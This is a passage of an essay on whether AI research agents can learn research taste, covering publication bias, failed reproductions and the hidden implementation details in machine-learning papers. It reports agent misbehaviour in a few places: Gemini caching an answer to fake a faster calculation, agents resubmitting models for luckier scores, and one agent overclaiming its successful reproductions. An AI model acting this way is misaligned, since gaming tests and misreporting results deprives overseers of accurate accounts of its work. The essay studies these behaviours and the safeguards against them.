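The first objection is that experiments in many fields require too many resources for this kind of learning. Even in Si and colleagues' study of a very small language model, each round of reinforcement learning could occupy 1,024 processors for 25 minutes, which comes to about 29,000 processor-hours over 68 rounds. A developer could not repeat a full-scale training run thousands of times.

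Supporters reply that an agent can learn from cheaper substitutes for full experiments. In *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the agent consult its records first and run a small pilot experiment only when the records don't settle the question. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) proposes taking rewards from a learned model instead of running every solution. Both approaches should save money, but an agent can learn to exploit the learned model's errors, and small experiments can mislead. The filtering team's advantage shrank as its models grew, but in Anthropic's study the chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

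Slow or missing feedback is harder to deal with. An agent can measure within an hour whether a change reduced a model's error, but a field may take years to learn whether the research question mattered, and it never learns this for most of the questions it abandons. Chen and colleagues expect this to slow alignment research in particular, because some failures may appear only when agents work for days. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a worse problem: automated research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. An agent that learned from judgments that missed these errors would get better at making errors that look convincing.

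Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast which interventions will work and looking for quick measurements that predict slow outcomes. Citation counts might serve as an early sign that a question mattered, though they have the weaknesses described earlier. A forecaster also needs past outcomes to learn from. For choosing problems, those would have to come mainly from human history, so the agent would still depend on the record that learning from its own experiments was meant to make unnecessary.

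The remaining objection is that agents may learn to raise the score without making real progress. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), agents selected training data for mathematics. Their later strategies scored higher on the measure they could see, but performance on a separate competition test peaked at 46.67% and ended at 41.11%, still above the baseline of 33.33%.

In Li and colleagues' study, Gemini learned a worse lesson from an earlier task. When asked to speed up a standard calculation, it stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it when the timing began. Its best score appeared to rise by 0.620, although the calculation was no faster.

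Developers can respond by using several tests, hidden data and monitoring. Chen and colleagues used all three, and found that improving a model on only one test didn't produce a fix that worked more widely. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score, and none of these became a reported result. These precautions make a high score more likely to reflect real progress on the behavior being tested, but they don't help an agent decide which behavior to work on.

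## How much failure is missing from the machine learning literature

Suppose research teams have tried approach A fifty times and approach B ten times, and each approach has worked five times. If the teams publish only successes, the literature contains five papers in favour of each approach, and a reader can't tell that A works 10% of the time and B 50%. A team with time for six attempts has about a 98% chance of at least one success with B (1 − 0.5⁶), but only about a 47% chance with A (1 − 0.9⁶).

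Publishing a few failures may not fix this. If teams published every success and one failure in ten, A would appear to work about 53% of the time and B about 91%. Both figures are too high, though B still looks better. But suppose A is fashionable, and its supporters publish only one of its 45 failures, while teams working on B publish three of their five. Then A looks better, because it appears to work in five cases out of six and B in only five out of eight. To correct for this, a reader or a model would need to know how often teams publish failures of each approach.

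People who think papers leave out the path to the result see these failures as a large part of what a model needs. Those who would train models on the public record can reply that researchers drift away from approaches that keep failing, so a model could infer that an approach is weak from how few people keep using it. An agent that learns from its own experiments could try each approach ten times and count the failures, which is practical if an attempt takes an hour but not if it takes six months.

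### The file drawer

In 1979, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer" for studies that researchers complete but never publish. In the worst case he considered, journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the other 95% go unpublished.

Daniele Fanelli measured the share of positive results in more than 4,600 papers published between 1990 and 2007. The share passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005, as Lee (2026) recounts in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*. A high share doesn't prove that failures are missing, because scientists may be testing ideas that are likely to be right.

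In 2014, Annie Franco and colleagues followed social science experiments that had all gone through one programme, so they knew about the ones that never reached a journal. Researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up a strong result than a null one, and 40 points more likely to publish it. So researchers discard many failures before any journal can reject them.

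Journals can reduce the loss with registered reports, which they accept for publication before anyone knows the results. Lee cites a 2021 comparison by Anne Scheel and colleagues, in which 96% of 152 standard psychology papers had positive results but only 44% of 71 registered reports did. Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt.

### Weak baselines in machine learning

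The most detailed count in machine learning covers one narrow area, the use of neural networks to solve the partial differential equations that describe how fluids move. Standard numerical solvers can take a lot of computing time, so many researchers have trained networks to produce approximate solutions faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every article that compared the speed of such a network with that of a standard solver. They found 82, and 76 of them claimed that the network was faster.

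McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 papers had used a weak baseline, meaning a standard solver that was slower than it needed to be. Some authors compared a fast but rough network with a solver set to high precision, although the solver would also run faster at lower precision. Others chose an inefficient solver. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a better solver, it beat the network in seven. One network that its authors had described as 24 times faster than a solver was 10 times slower than the better one. A model trained on this literature would therefore learn to count some failures as successes.

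McGreivy and Hakim looked for hidden failures in papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular method that specialists know to be slower than standard solvers at this task. If researchers reported speed whatever the outcome, these papers would mention it about as often as the 76 papers that claimed a win. But 80% of those 76 papers gave the speed comparison in the abstract, while only 8% of a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks did, and only 12% of that sample gave it anywhere. Of the 232 abstracts in another sample that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results.

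McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence, not proof, that authors underreport negative results. Lee restates their claim more strongly, as a conclusion that researchers almost never publish results in which machine learning loses. McGreivy and Hakim's search ended in April 2023 and covered only fluids, where decades of numerical work had already produced strong alternatives to machine learning. We can't infer from it how often failures go unreported in work on language models.

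### No estimate for the field as a whole

Nobody has a good estimate of how much failure is missing from the machine learning literature as a whole. Franco and colleagues could calculate one for the experiments they studied because they had a list of everything researchers had run, and machine learning has no such list. AI companies' private logs might supply part of one, but outsiders can't see them.

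In the code histories that Gong, Gu and colleagues studied, researchers had abandoned 11.5% of the recorded decisions by the end. But all of these projects led to NeurIPS papers, so the figure leaves out projects that failed completely.

Position papers mostly assert that the problem exists. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, say that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, but they give no count. They blame rejection by journals and conferences, the time needed to write up a failure, and the few citations such papers get. They also list efforts to change this, including workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 where researchers registered their plans in advance, and a challenge to debunk common beliefs about deep learning.

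Another series of workshops, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", began at NeurIPS in 2020 and invites papers about ideas that seemed good and didn't work. These papers are useful examples of published failure, but we can't use them to estimate how many failures remain unpublished, because their authors chose to submit them.

### Predicting reactions from failed experiments

Chemists have better tests of whether failures help a model. The best known, by Paul Raccuglia and colleagues (2016), used notebooks from Alexander Norquist's laboratory at Haverford College, where his group makes crystals from metals, oxygen and organic molecules. Norquist told the college that a paper describing five compounds might draw on a hundred reactions. Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* reports that the team compiled nearly 4,000 reactions from the previous decade, many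 of them failures.

The team trained a model to predict whether a reaction would produce crystals, then tried it on 34 organic ingredients that nobody had tested in this kind of reaction. ChemistryViews reports that 89% of the reactions the model recommended succeeded, compared with 78% of those chosen by experienced chemists. The notebooks contained useful knowledge, but this comparison doesn't show how much of it came from the failures, because the model learned from the successes too. The abstract of a talk on the same chemistry, *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics*, describes a more direct comparison, in which leaving out the failed experiments made the models overconfident.

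Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a model learned from artificial failures as well as 22 successful reactions. That method beat ordinary training on the successes alone by less than 4 percentage points. With ten times as many successes, ordinary training improved by almost 14 points, to 68.5%, while the method that used failures reached only 63.2%.

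The researchers generated these failures by moving one atom in the product to the wrong position. They also tried the method on results from real experiments, where it improved accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points. It helped there even when they used all the available successes.

Failed experiments can also help researchers put into words what chemists know but haven't written down. Moosavi, Chidambaram and colleagues (*Capturing chemical intuition in synthesis of metal-organic frameworks*, 2019) wanted to capture the "unwritten guidelines" chemists use to find the right conditions for making these crystals. Because chemists rarely report failed attempts, the team had to reconstruct a typical series of them.

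These studies are mostly about implementation know-how, since people had already decided what to make.

### Models that learn what is popular

A model trained on published chemistry may learn what chemists usually do instead of what works best. Wiktor Beker and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to choose a solvent and a base for the Suzuki coupling, a common way to join two molecules, using more than 10,000 published examples. The networks did not do significantly better than always picking the most common choices. The team suspected causes including chemists' habits, the availability of ingredients and the lack of negative data.

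*What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* found that yields for another common reaction skew high in both patents and papers. Chemists may have improved low-yielding reactions before reporting them, so part of the shortage of failures may not come from hiding bad results.

In at least one area of chemistry, a model could not have inferred which ingredients work from how often chemists used them. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) examined crystals like those in Norquist's notebooks. The published structures contained 415 different organic ingredients, but 70 of them appeared in 79% of the structures. The team then ran 548 reactions under randomly chosen conditions, with about ten attempts for each of 55 ingredients. At least one attempt succeeded for 17 of the 27 popular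 ingredients and for 21 of the 28 unpopular or unused ones. The popular ingredients weren't significantly cheaper either.

Jia and colleagues also compared models trained on 467 reactions that chemists had chosen, including the failures, with models trained on 370 of the random reactions. On 110 new reactions, the best model trained on the chemists' choices was right 69% of the time, and the best model trained on random choices was right 79%. When these two models disagreed, the one trained on the chemists' choices always predicted failure, and it was wrong in 16 of 23 cases.

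The chemists had nearly always worked at the pH given in an earlier published recipe, so even their failures contained little information about other conditions. The test reactions were random too, which may have favoured the random training set. But the result suggests that a complete record of failures would still have the selective labels problem, because it would include only experiments that somebody chose to run.

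Jia and colleagues therefore recommend choosing some experiments at random from all those that are safe and feasible. The review *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* suggests using models to find reactions that will probably fail and automated equipment to run them.

### Two arguments about AI scientists

Chauhan and Lee extend these worries to AI systems that do research, but neither of them tested such a system. Chauhan's main measure is the "null result gap":

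Δ = (share of published claims presented as positive) − (share of published claims that are true)

Chauhan assumes that 92% of claims in the psychology literature are reported as positive. A project that repeated 100 psychology studies confirmed about 36% of them, which leaves a gap of about 56 percentage points. Chauhan argues that an AI system widens this gap at three stages, when it searches the literature, writes up its findings and judges the result. He assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to about 2.18. The multipliers are based loosely on studies of related biases, and nobody has measured them in an AI research system.

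The gap also doesn't measure missing failures, since it can be zero even when failures go unpublished. In the example of A and B, all ten published successes are real, so Δ = 1 − 1 = 0, but a reader still can't tell which approach works more often.

One of Chauhan's examples is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while. A large 2016 study found little support for it. An AI system that proposed new research on ego depletion without mentioning that study would be overlooking a published failure. Publishing more failures won't help much if models don't use them. In a test Chauhan cites, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns, and none of the reports mentioned the problem.

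Lee argues that leaving failures unpublished used to make sense because finding someone else's failed attempt took more effort than trying the idea again. Language models can search such reports quickly, so Lee thinks they are now worth publishing. Lee also expects models trained mostly on positive results to overrate an experiment's chance of success. To test this, Lee proposes giving models the plans of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, without the results, and asking how likely each trial was to succeed. A second experiment would test whether the predictions improve when the models also see reports of related failures. Lee ran neither experiment, and concedes that written failures may not help a model in the way that experience of failure helps a senior scientist.

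The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested discarded promising hypotheses after small tests, which gives some reason to doubt that models overestimate how often ideas succeed. But a model could overrate ideas in general and still give too much weight to one bad result, so the two experiments would be worth running.

### Bugs, poor tuning and wrong ideas

Many unpublished failures may teach a model very little. When a machine learning idea fails, the cause could be a bug, poor tuning or a wrong idea, and all three can produce the same disappointing score. Suppose a team thinks an idea has a 50% chance of being good. A bad idea would fail 98% of the time, but a good one would still fail 60% of the time because of bugs and poor tuning. After one failure, the chance that the idea is good drops only to

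(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 38%.

If a team tests so carefully that a good idea would fail only 10% of the time, a failed test lowers the chance that the idea is good to about 9%.

Adding unexamined failures to the record can even make it worse. If bugs caused 40 of A's 45 failures, then A succeeded in five of its ten fair trials, as often as B did. A model that counted all 45 failures would wrongly reject A. The papers on fluids already contain many false negatives of this kind. Each weak baseline made a standard solver look slow because researchers had set it up badly or picked an inefficient one.

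Lee accepts much of this and doesn't want researchers to publish every failed attempt. Lee thinks a sound experiment that found no effect is almost always informative, but a flawed one is worth reporting only if other people are likely to make the same mistake. Often nobody can tell whether the idea or the execution was at fault. Lee warns that a large number of careless failure reports might be worse than the current lack of reports.

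A model also learns more from failures that came close to success. Toniato and colleagues say that it learns little from ingredients paired with random, unrelated products. Their artificial failures were more useful because each differed from the right answer only in the position of an atom.

### What a useful negative result contains

Chauhan proposes that databases of negative results record the hypothesis, the procedure, the outcome, the size of the effect and its uncertainty, where the record came from, and a link to any plan registered in advance. In machine learning, a reader also needs enough detail to judge whether a bug or poor tuning caused the failure. The filtering team could have written a note like this when it gave up on showing the model easy pages first:

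| What the note should contain | What the team might have written |
|---|---|
| The idea and why it seemed promising | A small model may learn faster if it sees easy pages first |
| Evidence that the code worked | We checked by hand that the model received the pages in the right order |
| How much tuning the idea and the baseline received | Five learning rates with two runs each; we had tuned the baseline over the same five on an earlier project |
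| The smallest gain the test could detect | Repeated runs differed by about one point, so we could have missed a smaller gain |
| Where the result applies | Our smallest model only |
| Why the team stopped | We saw no gain at any learning rate, and the filtering runs needed the machines |

The reason for stopping is the part most relevant to research taste. From the scores alone, a reader would learn only that the idea didn't help a small model. A reader who also knows the reason can see how the team weighed a doubtful idea against a better use of its machines, and that the team might have continued if the machines had been free.

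## What failed reproductions show about unwritten know-how

A failed reproduction is easier to interpret than a failed new idea because someone has already reported that the method works. If a competent programmer follows every instruction in a paper and gets a much worse score, the paper may have left out something important. Failed reproductions are therefore some of the best evidence of how much implementation know-how papers omit.

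But a reproduction can also fail for other reasons. Suppose a second group tries to reproduce the filtering team's gain and finds none.

| Possible cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The paper omits a detail | The team's own code still produces the gain |
| The team was lucky | The gain disappears when the team's code runs with new random starting weights |
| A bug in the team's code flattered the filter | The gain disappears once someone fixes the bug |
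| The second group made a mistake | A third group succeeds using the same paper |
| Test questions leaked into the training text | The gain disappears on newly written questions |
| The second group had too little computing power | The gain appears when the group trains for as long as the team did |

Missing text can't explain every failed reproduction. According to *CORE-Bench* (2024), entrants in a 2022 reproducibility challenge only partly reproduced 10 of the 28 papers they tested, even though the code and data for all 28 were fully public. The outcome also depends on who tries. In 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to test papers from ICML, a large machine learning conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that an automated judge counted 266 of 2,226 papers as fully reproduced, and that independent teams got conflicting results on 242.

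### One programmer and 255 papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) is the best-known count. Raff analysed his own attempts to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017, excluding any paper whose code he had seen before reproducing its results. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He allowed some leeway, for example accepting a method as 300 times faster when the paper claimed 700. He succeeded with 162 papers (63.5%), one of them after four and a half years of intermittent work.

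Raff recorded 26 features of each paper, and ten were significantly related to whether he could reproduce it. He succeeded more often with papers that specified their hyperparameters (the settings that a researcher chooses by hand, such as the learning rate) and with papers that had more tables and fewer equations per page. He succeeded less often with papers that emphasised theory over practical details. Detailed pseudocode helped, but papers that gave only a terse list of steps did worse than papers with no pseudocode. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computer cluster, although he had access to one.

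The strongest predictor was how many times he had to read a paper before he had a complete program. He reproduced every paper he needed to read only once. This is partly circular, since a paper that is easy to turn into a program is likely to be easy to reproduce. The year of publication made no significant difference, and neither did whether the authors had released their code, which he wasn't using.

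He also wrote to authors about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only one of the other 24. The authors seem to have had the missing details, but *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) suggests that authors may instead have been more willing to reply when they knew their results would hold up. It adds that large replication studies in other disciplines found no similar benefit from involving the original authors.

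If the replies did help, much of the missing knowledge was relational tacit knowledge, which people can state once someone asks. This fits Raff's memory of his failures, in which he recalled ambiguous notation, missing steps, equations he had to derive himself, and small settings that made a big difference. He rarely suspected a result was false. But he had not recorded the reasons at the time, and a programmer with a different background might have failed on different papers.

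### The same algorithm in three programs

Reinforcement learning provides more direct measurements. Researchers often test its algorithms on simulated robots, such as HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that earns rewards for moving forward.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of luck on TRPO, a standard algorithm. They trained it on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance events. They then split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (*p* = 0.0016). According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. A careful reader could therefore fail to reproduce a result even if the paper omitted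 nothing.

Henderson and colleagues also found that scores differed between three public programs for TRPO, even with the same network and settings. On HalfCheetah, the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205, with standard errors of 140, 317 and 256, so luck probably does not explain the gap between the best and the worst. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the same programs scored 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828, so the program that did worst on HalfCheetah did best on Hopper.

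The programs differed in details that publications often leave out, such as the method used to train part of the network. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) points out that Henderson and colleagues did not investigate which of these details caused the differences in results.

### Where an algorithm's advantage came from

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) investigated the implementation details of PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017 as a refinement of TRPO. Both algorithms try to limit how much the robot's behavior changes in each round of training, because experience gathered under the old behavior is a poor guide to very different behavior. PPO does this by clipping, which means that training makes a successful action more likely but stops pushing its probability up once it has risen by a set fraction,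 such as 20%. Many researchers believed clipping was why PPO scored higher than TRPO.

The standard PPO program also contained nine details that the paper barely mentioned or left out. Engstrom and colleagues tested both algorithms with and without such details, training at least 80 agents for each score.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
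| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with similar details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

PPO normally includes the implementation details and TRPO does not. In these usual forms, PPO scored 501 points higher than TRPO on Walker2d, 470 higher on Hopper and 220 higher on Humanoid. When TRPO had similar details, PPO's lead fell to 242 points on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, and TRPO scored 224 points higher on Humanoid. This comparison may favour TRPO, because the researchers searched for the best combination of details for it but gave PPO the standard set. Still, PPO without the details was no better than plain TRPO on Walker2d, and only about 90 to 100 points better on Hopper and Humanoid.

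The details also affect what readers conclude about the research idea. PPO with well-chosen details but no clipping outscored PPO with clipping but without those details on all three robots. Someone who had only read the paper might have spent a year designing a better form of clipping. A researcher with otherwise good taste can therefore choose a poor problem because they lack this know-how.

### How reward scaling works

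One of the nine details is reward scaling. At each step, the program updates a running total in which older rewards count for less:

*R*ₜ = γ*R*ₜ₋₁ + *r*ₜ

Here *r*ₜ is the latest reward and γ is the share of the previous total that the program keeps, often 0.99. The program then divides *r*ₜ by the standard deviation of all the totals so far and trains on the result.

Suppose the first three rewards are 10, 0 and 20. The totals are 10, 9.9 and about 29.8, and their standard deviation is about 9.4, so the third reward becomes 20 / 9.4 ≈ 2.1. If the task's designer had made every reward 100 times larger, the standard deviation would also be 100 times larger, and the third reward would still become 2.1. Reward scaling therefore keeps the numbers the network learns from at a similar size, whatever units the designer chose.

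The size matters because other parts of the program use fixed limits. PPO trains a value network to predict future rewards. Under another of the nine details, the program stops pushing a prediction towards its target once the prediction has moved by a set amount, such as 0.2, in one round. That limit does little harm if the right prediction is around 1, but if it is around 300, the network may take far too long to get there. A programmer who copied the limit but not the scaling could therefore end up with a worse program than someone who copied neither.

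Programmers often subtract the average when they rescale data, but this program doesn't, and someone reproducing it could easily get this wrong. The Hopper robot earns a bonus for every step it stays upright. Subtracting the average reward would cancel most of that bonus, so the robot would have less incentive to stay upright.

A reader who leaves out reward scaling gets no error message. The robot still learns, but less well, and the reader may conclude that PPO is a weak algorithm. Engstrom and colleagues tested every combination of four of the details on two robots. Reward scaling, the choice of starting weights, and a learning rate that falls during training each had a significant effect.

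The paper left out this know-how, but OpenAI's public code included it. The code didn't mark it as important, much as Braginsky's book mentioned the greased thread without conveying how much it mattered. Readers sometimes find such gaps and ask about them on the project's GitHub page. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses these questions as a record of what hinders reproduction.

### An agent that fills in the missing details

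Li, Wang and colleagues (2026, *What Papers Don't Tell You*) built an agent called PaperRepro to recover such details automatically. They define tacit knowledge as the implementation decisions that an agent can't determine from the paper alone but can determine with more resources. They sort these decisions by the resource needed to determine them, using labels from Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge.

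| Label | What settles the decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Code from papers that the target paper cites | Which part of an earlier program the authors reused |
| Somatic | The results of running the new program | Whether the training log looks right |
| Collective | Many related programs and their results | How people in the field usually prepare the data |

PaperRepro works in four steps:

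1. Five language-model reviewers rank the cited papers that have public code, and the agent keeps the most relevant.
2. For each part of the new program, the agent decides whether to reuse existing code, adapt it or write its own.
3. It runs the program, reads the errors, logs and scores, and revises the code.
4. It consults a list of common practices, which it compiled earlier by reproducing 191 other papers, and revises the program again.

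Li, Wang and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers about recommender systems, time series and graph learning. They measured the gap between the scores of PaperRepro's code and the official code, as a percentage of the higher score. The gap averaged 10.04% for PaperRepro and 34.7% for the best rival, AutoReproduce, with both using Claude Opus 4.5. PaperRepro's gap ranged from about 3% on long-term forecasting to 25% on detecting anomalies in time series.

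The researchers also removed one component at a time and measured the gap in two of the fields.

| Component removed | Recommender systems | Time series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.77% | 9.94% |
| Reuse and adaptation of related code | 21.77% | 25.44% |
| Common practices from other papers | 36.88% | 38.66% |
| Selection of relevant papers | 44.33% | 47.66% |
| Feedback from running the program | 49.55% | 52.33% |

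Feedback from running the program made the largest difference, but some of that difference may come from ordinary debugging. A program that doesn't run scores zero, which is a gap of 100%. If nearly half the programs crashed without feedback and the rest were as good as before, the average gap would be about 50%. The experiment doesn't separate crashes from programs that ran but gave the wrong answer.

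The increases also aren't shares of the missing knowledge. For recommender systems, they add up to about 109 percentage points on a 100-point scale, so the components must overlap.

Another complication is that the feedback to an agent included how far its scores were from the paper's, so it could keep adjusting its program until they matched, even if it had the method wrong. To check for this, the researchers had experts rate how faithful the code was to the paper. PaperRepro averaged 8.49 out of 10 and AutoReproduce 6.23, so PaperRepro's better scores probably came at least partly from getting the method right.

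### Whether Collins's labels fit

Collins's relational label fits best, because authors leave out details they expect readers to know from earlier work, where a newcomer can find them. But his category also covers secrets and details that nobody noticed.

PaperRepro learns by trial and error as it runs code. Once it has found the right learning rate, anyone can write it down in one line. "Somatic" is the wrong word for this, because Collins uses it for knowledge held in a trained body or brain. The agent may also develop something like an eye for a bad training log, but these results don't test that separately from the information in the log.

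The label "collective" is partly right, because the agent learns conventions that belong to a field rather than to any one paper. But the agent writes these conventions down as a list, whereas Collins uses the term for an understanding that people acquire by taking part. In one case, the list began with rules about keeping data on the same processor, moved on to training tricks, and ended with advice to simplify a network's design, which comes close to research taste but is still a written rule.

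Collins also sorts knowledge by why people haven't stated it, whereas Li, Wang and colleagues sort it by what an agent needs to find it. In their scheme, the same missing learning rate could be relational if a cited program contains it, somatic if the agent has to find it by experiment, and collective if it is a convention in the field. Because their definition includes only decisions that the agent can recover with enough resources, the study can't measure how much know-how is unrecoverable.

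### Reproduction by agents in 2026

*PaperBench* (2025), a test from OpenAI, made reproduction a standard task for agents. It uses 20 papers from ICML 2024, and the agent must write the code from scratch without seeing the original. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) gives the agent one GPU and 24 hours for each paper. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes the marking scheme, which divides each reproduction into parts small enough for a language model to mark as pass or fail. The score is the share of parts passed, weighted by importance. The best agent at launch averaged 21.0%.

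The original authors helped OpenAI write the marking schemes by clarifying their methods and sharing extra material. This suggests that the papers alone were not enough even to decide what a correct reproduction would contain.

Newer agents score higher, though on different tasks. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) covers several sciences. Its best agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 59.1% across 93 tasks but scored above 90% on only 13. Two versions of Claude Fable were close behind. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.7% on modelling and 69.4% on execution, but only 52.8% on validation. Scores also varied by field, averaging 34% for radio-frequency filters and similar devices and 84% for computational materials science.

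*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much released code helps. The researchers gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, each with one result to reproduce. The strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of papers with released code, data and trained weights, 27% when the weights were missing, and 12% when the code was missing. Muse Spark 1.2 did best on the papers without code, at 15%. Each rate comes from a different set of papers, so those without code may also have been harder in other ways. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so these rates may understate what the strongest agents can do.

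Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so lack of computing time wasn't the main obstacle. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before spending computing time on it. Another 76 runs followed the method faithfully but missed the target. No person had tried these reproductions on the same computers, so Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent, luck or the hardware was to blame.

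Agents also misjudged their own results. MiniMax-M2.7 reported reproducing 43 papers, but the automated auditor confirmed only 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underestimated its results, reporting 19 successes when the auditor confirmed 27. Knowing when to trust a result and when to keep going is part of research taste, so reproduction tests some of it.

### What a known answer leaves out

Reproduction is still easier than original research in one important way, because the agent knows what the answer should be. If its score is 15% below the paper's, it has good reason to look for a mistake. The people who invented the method had no number to compare against, so when an early version did badly, they had to decide whether to look for a bug or give up on the idea. Raff could keep returning to one paper for four and a half years partly because someone had reported that the method worked.

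The agent also doesn't have to choose the problem, because it starts with a method that somebody thought worth developing and reviewers thought worth publishing. It can recover the settings that made PPO work by running code, and PaperRepro is good evidence that agents can do this for recent papers in at least three fields. But a researcher in 2016 had to decide whether improving TRPO was a better use of her year than her other possible projects, and reproducing PPO would not show an agent how to make that choice.

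## Whether machine learning carries less tacit knowledge than laboratory science

Many people expect machine learning to depend less on unwritten knowledge than laboratory science does. Machine learning's apparatus is text that anyone can copy exactly, and results often arrive within hours, so little should depend on a researcher's hands or on where she works. An agent that can't find a setting in a paper can try several values and see which one works, while a physicist who puts too much grease on the silk thread holding a crystal has to hang the crystal again, and may never learn that the grease was the problem.

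In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) credits AI's rapid progress to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can re-run exactly, and holding public challenges with an agreed score. In a field with all three, he writes, a researcher can be running another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. He thinks machine learning has adopted these practices most fully, and he describes its papers as little more than press releases for the code and data. If he is right, gaps in the papers matter less, because a copied program includes every instruction, even those whose importance nobody noticed. By contrast, one group built an apparently exact copy of the TEA laser that never worked.

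But working in code doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce the results. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a 2018 analysis of cognitive science and psychology in which 38% of the shared code was unusable and only 31% of the workflows could be reproduced. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that even the same training program can produce different scores, because some processor routines vary slightly from run to run.

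### Two experiments, step by step

The bench experiment in this comparison comes from Jeff Shrager, a computer scientist and psychologist who joined a plant biology laboratory in 2000 and kept a diary of what he learned. He studied cyanobacteria, single-celled organisms that live by photosynthesis. Strong light can make them produce reactive oxygen, which damages the cell. Shrager disabled genes and changed the light to find which genes protect the cell. *Hypernormal science and its significance* (Collins, Shrager and colleagues, 2023) describes his training and the objections to his result. The other experiment is one of the filtering team's training runs.

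| Step | Filtering run | Shrager's experiment | Where unwritten knowledge enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Does filtering web pages help a small model? | Which genes protect the cells from strong light? | In both, as a judgment about what is worth the time |
| Get the materials | Download the pages and code | Order custom DNA online and find the laboratory's own samples | Mostly at the bench, where only a notebook explained the labels on hundreds of tubes |
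| Follow the method | Run a script that contains every setting | Follow a standard manual | At the bench, in handling that takes practice; in the run, in why the team chose those settings |
| Watch for trouble | Look at the error curve | Check that the cells are growing | In both, as a trained eye |
| Interpret the result | Is a gain on one reading test real? | Does a lamp that is either on or off tell us about dawn and dusk? | In both, as a judgment about what the test can show |

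The claim holds best in the middle rows of the table, where a script removes most of the handling and lets others copy the method exactly. A script makes little difference in the first and last rows, which are about research taste. The only objection to Shrager's published result that Collins and colleagues report is that the lamp's light should have changed gradually, as light does in nature, but nobody questioned whether Shrager, a newcomer, had handled the cells properly.

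### Twelve answers from the same public data

Astronomy is a good test of the claim because much of it is running programs on public data. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had AI agents try to reproduce 14 published studies from start to finish. Of the 13 *Nature* papers they examined, 11 left at least one choice open, so nobody could get from the data to the published number without guessing.

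They studied the remaining paper, about old stars near the centre of the Milky Way, in more detail. The agents restored its main finding every time: stars that contain few heavy elements crowd towards the centre. They had more trouble with a number that describes how far those stars spread out, which the paper gives as about 2.7 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). The paper left three choices unclear:

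- which stars to include, since the stated rule selected nearly 30,000 but the published analysis used 18,000 to 20,000
- whether to leave out the sky close to the plane of the galaxy
- whether to correct a small, known error in the measured parallaxes, the tiny shifts in position that reveal a star's distance

Wang and colleagues listed three options for the first choice and two for each of the others, then ran all 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and one was about 2.70.

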